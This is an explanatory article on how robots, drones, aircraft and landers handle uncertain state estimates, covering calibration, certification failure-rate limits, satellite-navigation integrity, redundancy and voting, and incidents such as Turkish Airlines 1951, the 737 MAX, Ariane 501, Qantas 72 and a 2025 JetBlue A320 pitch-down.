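# Handling uncertainty in robots and aircraft where a confident error is fatal

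## What a confident error is and how it enters a control loop

A delivery drone, an airliner on autopilot and a spacecraft descending to Mars must infer their position and speed from sensor readings, and they act on the result. Engineers call this result a state estimate, and it can also include attitude (which way the machine points and tilts). Wrong altitude estimates led to the loss of two landers. In 2016, the computer of the European Mars lander Schiaparelli calculated that the craft was below ground when it was about 3.7 km up, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. In 2023, the software of the HAKUTO-R lunar lander estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 km above the Moon, as its operator ispace (2023) reported.

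Anyone trying to prevent such losses faces three questions. How do engineers build a machine that survives its own wrong estimates? Why are they so cautious, and is it because a crash is expensive and final in a way that a bad score during an AI model's training is not? And how can anyone assure the safety of a learned controller? A learned controller is a controller, or part of one, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C follows a written rule, but one that derives its schedule from a household's past habits is a learned controller, and its owner cannot work out from its program what it will do on the first cold night in September.

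### The loop, step by step

In a control loop, a machine repeatedly senses, estimates its situation, chooses an action and acts. As a hypothetical example, a delivery drone is descending towards a marked pad at 2 metres per second, and its loop runs ten times a second. Its altimeter measures height, and its camera network, a neural network, computes the pad's position from the images of a downward-facing camera. The landing is safe if the drone touches down within 1.0 m of the pad's centre, and the drone can abort by climbing away at any time before touchdown.

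In one cycle of the loop, the altimeter returns a reading and the camera records an image. The software uses these to estimate that the drone is 10 m up and that the pad's centre is 0.4 m to the left. It compares this estimate with the goal and commands the drone to keep descending while moving left. The motors change speed and the drone tilts. A tenth of a second later the drone is 20 cm lower, and the cycle starts again with new readings.

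Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, find that human and computer drivers go through the same two stages in the middle of this cycle. The driver infers the present and future state of the world, then chooses an action weighted by risk. In many machines, separate software modules do these two jobs. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, describe the classic arrangement as a chain in which perception and localisation modules pass their outputs to planning and control modules. In a drone built this way, the planning module receives "0.4 m to the left" and plans with that, without ever receiving the picture of the pad.

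The loop can correct errors such as a gust pushing the drone half a metre to the right, because the next image shows the shift and the next command undoes it. But it can't correct an error in the position estimate itself. Let *d* be the drone's true horizontal position relative to the pad's centre, measured along one line, and suppose the camera network reports *d* + *b*, where *b* is a constant error. The controller steers until the reported position is zero, which happens when *d* = −*b*. So even a drone with perfect motors and steering lands |*b*| from the centre, and lands safely only if |*b*| is at most 1.0 m. With *b* = 1.5 m, it lands half a metre outside the safe area, although the reported position stays at zero all the way to the ground once the drone has settled on its course.

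A descent from 10 m takes five seconds, or fifty cycles of the loop. In that time, a person watching a screen would have to notice that the picture and the reported position disagree, decide which to believe and send a command. There may be nobody in a position to try under Part 108, the rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed for drones flying beyond their operator's sight. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the proposal, the people in charge would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not steer. Industry groups objected that this shuts out manual control. The FAA reasoned that the industry already relies on technology more than on human intervention to keep flights safe, as quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches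 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### Errors with and without a warning

If nobody can step in, the machine needs its own fallback, which is an action it takes when it can no longer rely on normal operation, such as stopping, climbing away or handing over to a person. A driver who pulls over because he can no longer see the road in fog is using a fallback. The invented drone's fallback is to climb, but it needs a trigger. Suppose the camera network reports a margin of error along with the pad's position, and the drone climbs whenever that margin means it could be more than 1.0 m off centre. Three landings might then go as follows.

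| Estimate | Reported distance from centre | Reported margin | True distance | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 m | ±0.3 m | 0.2 m | lands | safe |
| Wrong, with a warning | 0 m | ±2.0 m | 1.5 m | climbs away | second attempt |
| Wrong, without a warning | 0 m | ±0.3 m | 1.5 m | lands | misses the safe area |

The landing that misses results from a confident error, which is a wrong estimate or decision that the system reports, or acts on, as if it were reliable. The planning software receives the same numbers in that landing as in the safe one, so no rule that uses only those numbers, however cautious, could land the drone in one case and make it climb in the other. The fallback works but stays unused, because nothing in the numbers indicates when the drone needs it. A remedy has to add evidence, for instance from a second sensor, or make the margin reflect the actual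 error more accurately.

A warning can also accompany a correct estimate. This false alarm uses some of the drone's battery and delays it by a few minutes, which matters little once but would make the drone impractical if it happened at every delivery. Cooke and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that plans for the worst and therefore passes every motorway exit on the way to the airport, because leaving the lane would bring it too close to other vehicles. A machine can avoid every confident error by always raising a warning, so engineers aim for a tolerable rate of undetected error in a machine that still does its job.

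A system that passes on a wrong value without flagging it is confident in this sense, even if it reports no margin of error. This happened on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 that crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people. During the approach, the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, showed −8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010). The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used this reading as the aircraft's height and reduced thrust to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot kept following the descent path.

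The trained pilots in the cockpit did not catch the error in time. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, found that the altimeter fault produced no failure flag, light or other direct warning. For 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as the crew expected, because it had to lose height and speed together and idle thrust does both. Then, for about 30 seconds, the speed fell below the selected landing speed while the crew were finishing the landing checklist. By the time the stick shaker (a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall) went off, it was too late to recover. The crew's fallback was a go-around, in which pilots break off an approach and climb, but it looked as though they could continue the approach.

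The crew had noticed trouble with the left altimeter earlier in the descent. They were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter, and their training and manuals suggested that this was enough protection. Dekker found that the manuals didn't mention that the autothrottle always takes its height from the left altimeter. The crew therefore had reason to doubt the sensor, but the autothrottle kept acting on its readings. Dekker was scathing about the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which amounted to telling crews to mistrust the automation and watch it more closely. He argued that people are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, and that the advice left a single fault able to cause the same accident again. The sequence of events is much more certain than the crew's reasoning, since, as Dekker concedes, accounts of why pilots acted as they did always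 remain open to dispute.

The closest real counterpart to the invented drone is Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s were returning to a pad at a test range in Oregon when, four minutes apart, they cut power to all six propellers, one at 217 feet (66 m) and the other at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, traced the shutdowns to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The readings led the software to register a landing and stop the propellers. An object dropped from 66 m reaches the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Stopping the propellers also removed the fallback of climbing.

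The cause of the lidar failure is less clear. Bloomberg, drawing on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reported that a software update had made the sensor more prone to errors in rain. But *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING, says that the Board's final report found no rain in the area that day. In both accounts, the drones acted on a wrong altitude. The removal of two metal prongs is also disputed. The prongs physically confirmed touchdown on the previous model, but Amazon left them off the MK30. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the prongs might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that reporting misleading and said that it had found other ways to replicate what the prongs did.

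### When a stated margin deserves belief

The ±0.3 m in the table can be trusted only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the estimate is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a 90% bound on a predicted position should contain the true position 90% of the time on average (Cooke et al.).

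A system that is calibrated on average can still be wrong most of the time in particular conditions. Suppose that nine-tenths of the drone's landings take place in daylight, where its 90% bounds hold 95% of the time, and the rest at dusk, where they hold 45% of the time. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the bounds are perfectly calibrated overall but fail 55% of the time at dusk. Ordinary deep neural networks tend not to be calibrated even on average. Cooke and colleagues report that the probabilities these networks output are usually overconfident. Even an accurate margin doesn't help if the planning software ignores it, which is why Deglurkar and colleagues argue that a measure of uncertainty gets its meaning from what the later modules do with it.

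Some uncertainty is noise, which more data would not remove. A car waiting at a junction may turn left or go straight on, and no amount of recorded traffic will show which this driver is about to do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data. Cooke and colleagues imagine a prediction model trained on traffic in the UK, where people drive on the left, and then used in the Netherlands. Dutch traffic is out of distribution for the model, meaning that it is unlike the training data. Training the model on Dutch data would remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the more likely source of confident errors, because a network can learn how large the noise is from its training data but cannot learn from that data how uncertain to be about situations missing from it.

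One defence is to state in advance where the machine may work. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. For the invented drone, these might be daylight, light wind and a pad free of snow. The list can miss an important condition if nobody thought of it. Amazon discovered that dust was interfering with its drones' altitude sensors after it had begun flying in the Arizona desert, according to FLYING, and it suspended the service in January 2025 until it had dealt with the problem.

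### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

How useful a warning is depends on what the machine can do next. Designers can let a warehouse robot stop at the slightest doubt, because with its motors off it is harmless, even if it blocks the aisle, and a person can go and inspect it. Confident errors are still dangerous, because a robot whose scanner wrongly reports an empty aisle will not stop for a person standing there. A car is an intermediate case because it can also stop, but stopping in the fast lane is dangerous.

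An aircraft in the air has no such resting state. It must keep flying until it lands, so every fallback needs thrust and some usable estimate of attitude and height. A lander close to the surface usually cannot even delay the landing. The invented drone can climb and try again, but climbing carries its own risks. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it rose from a customer's backyard. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. Nobody was hurt. A year later, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, as Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, and the FAA is investigating.

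The designer of an aircraft must provide both a warning that the altimeter has failed and a way to keep flying without it.

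## Deciding how much undetected error is tolerable

No warning system catches every fault, so a designer has to decide how often an instrument may be wrong without triggering a warning. Makers of large passenger aircraft can follow the procedure in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and rate the severity of the outcome. The rating determines the maximum frequency allowed for that outcome, which they then divide among the parts whose failures could cause it.

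For the invented drone, height measurement needs at least two entries on the list. If the altimeter stops working and the software detects this, the drone climbs away and a parcel arrives late. If the altimeter wrongly indicates a touchdown and the software stops the propellers, as happened on Amazon's two MK30s, the drone falls on whatever is below. The designer can tolerate a late parcel every week but a falling drone almost never.

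### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's scale for passenger aircraft has five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience | no limit |
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
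| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies for 60,000 hours, a failure at the catastrophic limit of one per billion hours will happen 0.06 times on average in the life of the fleet. No test programme could measure such a rate directly, so manufacturers calculate it from the rates of more common failures.

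The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all system failures together should cause less than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities later used the same reasoning and admitted in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* that they had chosen the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

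A former UK military rule, the MAA's *RA1230 Issue 6*, allowed one aircraft loss from technical faults per million flying hours. This was ten times the British civil total, although the military figure also covered structural failures. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft designed using them have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

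A separate rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however rare the manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree would not occur, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it. The rule makes sense because data on component failures are imprecise. Nobody can check a claim that one part fails once in a billion hours, but engineers can observe the failure rates of two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours.

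Multiplying two rates can still hide a weakness if one of the failures is silent. In an example from the FAA, a catastrophe requires two parts to fail. The first has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The second fails silently at a rate of 4 per million hours, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed is 4 in 1,000. The product is one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. The design is still unacceptable because the FAA limits the probability of the silent failure to 1 in 1,000. Checking the second part every 250 hours would meet that requirement.

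### Integrity in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has the most developed practice for limiting undetected error. GPS alone isn't reliable enough to guide an airliner down to a runway in cloud, so Europe and the United States monitor it with systems called EGNOS and WAAS. Ground stations at precisely known positions measure the errors in the GPS signals. The systems broadcast corrections to aircraft, along with bounds on the remaining errors. Engineers call the trustworthiness of such a system its integrity, which includes its ability to warn users in time when they should not rely on it.

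The *alert limit* is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without a warning, which for the drone is 1.0 m. The aircraft cannot measure its true error, so its receiver computes a *protection level*, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the pilots are not allowed to use the system for that operation. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding the alert limit and the warning. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning within that time.

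The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the international requirements for a Category I precision approach, which can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 m) before the pilots must see the runway. The integrity risk must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach, and the time to alert is 6 seconds. The alert limit is 40 m horizontally and between 10 and 35 m vertically. An older table on Navipedia, the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopaedia, gives a vertical limit of only 10 to 15 m. A system that uses a vertical limit above 10 m must now meet extra conditions. For instance, the probability that its vertical error exceeds 10 m when there is no fault must be less than 1 in 10 million per 150 seconds.

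A six-second time to alert suits an airliner, which descends about 22 m in that time at 70 metres per second on a three-degree slope. The invented drone's whole descent takes five seconds, so a warning that took six could arrive after it had landed.

The protection level depends on which satellites the receiver is using. The vertical protection level is 5.33 × √(Σ *s*ᵢ²σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the standard deviation that the receiver assigns to the error in its measured distance to satellite *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the vertical error that one metre of error in that distance would cause. A normally distributed error is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero about once in 10 million times.

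Engineers check the results with a Stanford diagram, which plots the protection level against the true error at a place whose position they know exactly. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, describe the cases that it separates. With a vertical alert limit of 35 m, they might look like this:

| Case | Protection level | True error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
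| Normal operation | 20 m | 5 m | the aircraft continues safely |
| System unavailable | 45 m | 5 m | the aircraft breaks off, needlessly as it turns out |
| Misleading information | 20 m | 28 m | the aircraft continues; the bound was wrong but the error is tolerable |
| Hazardously misleading information | 20 m | 50 m | the aircraft continues with an intolerable error |

The drone that landed 1.5 m off while reporting ±0.3 m belongs in the last row. The third row matters too, because a bound that has failed without causing harm may later fail by a larger margin. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, go further and use the word "hazardously" for any error larger than its protection level.

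A system can be unsafe even if its diagram has no points in the last two rows. In one example, a receiver uses eight satellites and has a vertical protection level of 33.3 m, against an alert limit of 50 m for that type of approach. If the measured distance to one satellite is wrong by 25 m, the other seven outweigh it and the height is only 4 m off. But if the receiver then loses one particular satellite low on the horizon, the faulty one gains influence and the error jumps to just over 50 m. The protection level rises only to 48.6 m, still below the alert limit, so the receiver gives no warning. Walter and colleagues simulated 3,724 satellite arrangements with a hidden fault of this kind, and no points appeared in those two rows as long as the receiver used every satellite. Tossaint and colleagues therefore plot the results for every combination of four or more satellites. By that stricter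 test, no error exceeded its protection level at any monitored EGNOS station in more than three months of 2006.

The limit must also hold for each approach, not just on average. Walter and colleagues allow engineers to average over a dangerous condition, such as the first moments of a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, only if it is rare and nobody can predict or detect it. Dusk comes every day, so by this standard the hypothetical drone's dusk landings would have to meet the limit on their own, no matter how safely it lands in daylight.

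### What caution costs

Wider bounds make dangerous errors rarer, but they also make the system unavailable more often. WAAS broadcasts bounds about three times as wide as fault-free conditions would justify, because it must allow for faults it cannot detect. If the drone also tripled its margin, ±0.3 m would become ±0.9 m, and it could still land when its measured position was over the centre. But ±0.4 m would become ±1.2 m, and the drone would climb away from a pad it would almost certainly have hit.

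EGNOS became unavailable for some approaches in October 2023, when solar activity disturbed the upper atmosphere and pushed its protection levels above the alert limits. This affected aircraft in parts of southern Europe and, on 21 October, also in the north. The European Union reports that no dangerous error occurred without a warning. EGNOS meets the integrity requirement in full, but its service is interrupted more often than the international standard allows. The standard is 8 interruptions per million 15-second periods, while the EGNOS service commitment is only fewer than 100 per million, even in the core of its area. Authorities may still approve its use if they take measures to cope with the interruptions.

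How sure a drone must be before it lands depends on how much worse a crash is than an abort. Let *p* be the probability that landing now ends in a crash, *L* the loss from a crash and *C* the loss from an abort. The expected loss is *pL* for landing and *C* for aborting, so the drone should land only if *pL* < *C*, or *p* < *C*/*L*. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an abort, the drone should land only when *p* is below 0.001. If its detector gives a 99% probability of a safe landing, *p* is 0.01. The expected loss from landing is then ten times the loss from aborting, so the drone should climb away.

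This assumes that an abort is safe, but one of Amazon's drones clipped a cable while climbing. If climbing away ends in a crash with probability *q*, an abort costs *C* + *qL*, and the drone should land if *p* < *C*/*L* + *q*. With *q* = 0.0005, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.0015. For a Moon lander just above the surface, *q* may be close to 1, and then it should continue even if its detector signals a serious risk of error.

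The rule also doesn't limit the number of crashes. An operator with 10,000 landings a day, each with *p* = 0.0009, would comply with it and still lose nine drones a day on average. A regulator who finds that intolerable needs to limit the frequency of crashes as well. The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*, the loss from a crash. If an abort costs $2, a ratio of 1,000 puts *L* at $2,000, which might cover the drone and the parcel. If the drone could fall on someone and the operator puts *L* at $10 million, the threshold drops to 2 in 10 million.

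### Missing hazards and underrated ones

These limits apply only to hazards that someone has listed. In late 1999, the FAA set up a panel of experts after doubts arose about the design of WAAS and its builders' plan for proving it safe. In its first two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to meet the integrity requirement. Walter and colleagues, reporting on the panel's work, write that the most important need was a validated list of threats, which was also what the project had originally lacked most. Intuition is a poor guide to what belongs on that list, because a fault that seems negligibly rare can still be too frequent. A fault that occurs once a century has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given hour, which is too high for a system that must fail less than once in 10 million approaches.

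Their published list, which they describe as incomplete, includes satellite clocks, the atmosphere, reflected signals and faulty receivers, but not sabotage. False correction messages can cause large, unbounded errors, according to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact of Spoofing of Differential GNSS Correction Messages?*. The European Union leaves the detection and control of deliberate interference to local authorities. An integrity risk of 2 in 10 million therefore does not indicate the danger when someone is attacking the signal.

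A hazard can also be put in the wrong class. Classing a hazardous failure as major makes the permitted rate 100 times higher. The assumption most likely to cause this mistake is that the crew will notice the failure and deal with it. The FAA lets manufacturers assume this, but also tells them to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. It does not think anyone can yet quantify crew error, so the class depends on judgement. The faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 would have been only a nuisance if the crew had noticed the loss of speed at once.

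Underrating a hazard also removes a safeguard, because the rule that no single failure may cause a hazard applies only to catastrophic hazards. A designer who expects the crew to handle a malfunction can let a function depend on one sensor, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX.

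## Building redundancy that does not fail all at once

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. But MCAS, a new flight control function, used only one of them on each flight. When that sensor's reading passed a limit, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it did so again after the pilots had corrected it. False high readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The unused sensor was working on both flights. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

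### Detecting a fault and outvoting it

Comparing two units reveals that one is wrong, but not which. If the invented drone had two altimeters that read 10 m and 0 m, its software could not tell which to use. The drone could still climb away, and two units are enough wherever such a fallback exists. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces at the edges of the wing. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when the programs disagreed.

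Using two altimeters interrupts more landings. Suppose each altimeter fails with probability *p* = 0.001 per flight. At least one of the two then fails on about 0.2% of flights, and the drone abandons the landing each time. But a wrong height passes unnoticed only if both altimeters fail on the same flight and by a similar amount.

With a third altimeter, the drone can carry on if one fails. If the readings are 10.1 m, 9.9 m and 0 m, the software takes the middle one and ignores the failed altimeter. This can go wrong only if at least two altimeters fail. The probability that exactly two fail is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability that all three fail is *p*³. The total is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.000003, which is more than 300 times lower than the probability of failure with a single altimeter.

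Voting works only if all the computers receive the same values to vote on. A faulty unit can send different values to different receivers, for instance because its signal is so weak that one receiver registers a 1 and another a 0. Suppose the drone has three flight computers, A, B and C, and only A is connected to the altimeter. A develops a fault and sends "land" to B but "climb" to C. When B and C compare what they received, C reports "climb" to B. B would receive the same report if A had sent "land" to both and C were faulty, so B cannot determine which computer to disregard.

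A fourth computer, D, solves this. A sends its value to B, C and D, which exchange what they received, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If A is faulty and sends "land", "land" and "climb", the other three computers all have the same three values and choose "land". If D is faulty and garbles what it passes on, B and C each still have two correct values out of three. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating *f* faults of this kind takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers, unless the computers can sign their messages so that others can detect tampering. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four computers, and tolerating two takes seven. The result guarantees only that the working computers act alike, so if A's altimeter is wrong, they will all agree on the wrong height.

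### When one cause disables every copy

The figure of 0.000003 depends on the altimeters failing independently. Suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as rain on three lidars of the same model. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, about 17 times the probability of a majority failing by coincidence. The total probability of a majority failing is then about 0.000053, only 19 times lower than the probability of a single altimeter failing.

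Two more altimeters of the same model would make coincidental failures rarer but would not change the 0.00005 probability of a shared failure. Cutting the shared proportion of failures from 5% to 1% would reduce the total probability to about 0.000013. A designer who already has three altimeters should therefore spend any further money on making them different from one another.

Identical units can share up to 100% of their software failures. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, had two inertial reference units, which measure attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the launch on 4 June 1996, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity became too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later, so the main computer had no working unit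 to switch to. The computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

The engineers had taken the code from Ariane 4, whose slower horizontal acceleration never produced such a large number. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board criticised the design's assumption that a unit would fail because of a random hardware fault. Switching to an identical backup works well against that kind of fault.

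### Writing the program more than once

An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the software separately from one specification and have the machine follow the majority. Advocates of this method, N-version programming, assumed that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by having students at two American universities write 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its 241 results per test with those of a heavily tested reference program.

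The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared education does not explain the joint failures.

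The faults suggest that parts of the problem were hard for everyone. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment, blaming its results on a casual classroom process and inadequate testing. They said identical faults were rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote compares outputs, and that two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs for the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of independence.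 Its 64-page specification also prescribed so much of the design that, in Knight and Leveson's view, the programs were practically the same.

The critics also argued that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failed programs give similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system in which most programs have failed cannot do its job, whether or not the wrong answers are similar. How strong that reply is depends on the machine. Wrong answers that differ at least reveal a fault, which is enough for a railway signal that can turn red but not for an aircraft that needs a command for its elevators.

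*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a larger project led by David Eckhardt of NASA, provides better evidence. Four universities supplied 20 programs, using a method similar to the UCLA group's, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this team also found that the programs did not fail independently. That makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students, although all these programs were small and Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from one application.

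Voting reduced failures in both experiments. Sets of three programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was about 30-fold. A manufacturer can therefore expect a worthwhile gain from separately written programs, but cannot multiply their failure rates to arrive at one in a billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more testing could not justify the multiplication, because no experiment can confirm independence at failure rates that low.

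### Nine processors and one program

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Within each computer, one processor issues commands while the other two monitor it. The three computers exchange their results and use the middle value. All nine processors run the same program, but Boeing's supplier translated it into machine code with three different compilers.

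This protects the aircraft against a design flaw in one type of processor or an error in one compiler. It does not protect against a mistake in the program or its specification, so Boeing also provided ways to bypass the computers. The pilots can send their control movements directly to the electronics that drive the control surfaces, and steel cables still connect the cockpit to the horizontal tail and two of the spoilers (panels on top of the wing).

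Different processors also cannot correct a false measurement that all of them receive. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth. The software in its air data unit had begun using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, so it sent false accelerations to the flight computers.

### One bad source among three

Qantas flight 72 had three working flight computers and two working air data units when it dived on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pushing the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

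The computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of two units' readings. If one of these strayed too far from the median of all three units' readings, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the current values. A single spike was over by then. But a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the filter stopped holding the old value, and the computers treated the spike as valid data. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

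A fault that needs such exact timing is hard to find by testing. This was the only known pitch-down of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, and the two other known cases of similar spikes had not upset the aircraft. Investigators never established what made the unit send the spikes. A particle from space may have flipped a bit in its memory, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), but *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that the investigators considered this extremely unlikely.

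### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

The same suspicion arose after a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet on 30 October 2025. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced on the unofficial site NTSB Reports (2025). The Board has not determined a cause, but its report cites an Airbus assessment that the software design of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) may have contributed.

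An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), and three other computers of a different design can take over some of their work. One ELAC normally moves the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down, while the others stand by. The design therefore needs a way to transfer control, and that transfer can go wrong. A JetBlue A320 pitched nose-down for four to five seconds, and the movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. This notice from the French accident investigators is based on preliminary information from the US authorities.

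On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to remove the latest ELAC software, version L104, before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributes the problem to a vulnerability to solar flares that earlier versions did not have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day that made the removal compulsory. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which has since replaced that order, explains that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators so violently that the aircraft would exceed its structural limits.

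Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Astronomy reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December 2025. Most of the affected aircraft only needed to go back to the previous software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours' work and $255 in labour costs per aircraft, for about 550 aircraft on the US register.

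Evidence about solar activity weakens Airbus's radiation explanation. In a press release quoted by Astronomy, researchers at the University of Surrey said there was no solar event of concern on the day of the incident and that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal. Two weeks later, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times the usual level. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* (2025), an aviation analyst's newsletter, found no reports of aircraft pitching down during that storm, although thousands of A320s had not yet received the fix. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the ELAC's manufacturer, Thales, and their lawyers also question the radiation account, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

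None of this rules out a particle as the cause. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system strike aircraft all the time, and SIDC considers one the most plausible cause. SIDC also reports that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and eliminated all of them except a flipped bit. But Airbus has an interest in the answer, and its argument depends on having thought of every scenario. The uneventful November storm is also weak evidence against a particle, since a bit may have to flip in a particular place at a particular moment to do any harm.

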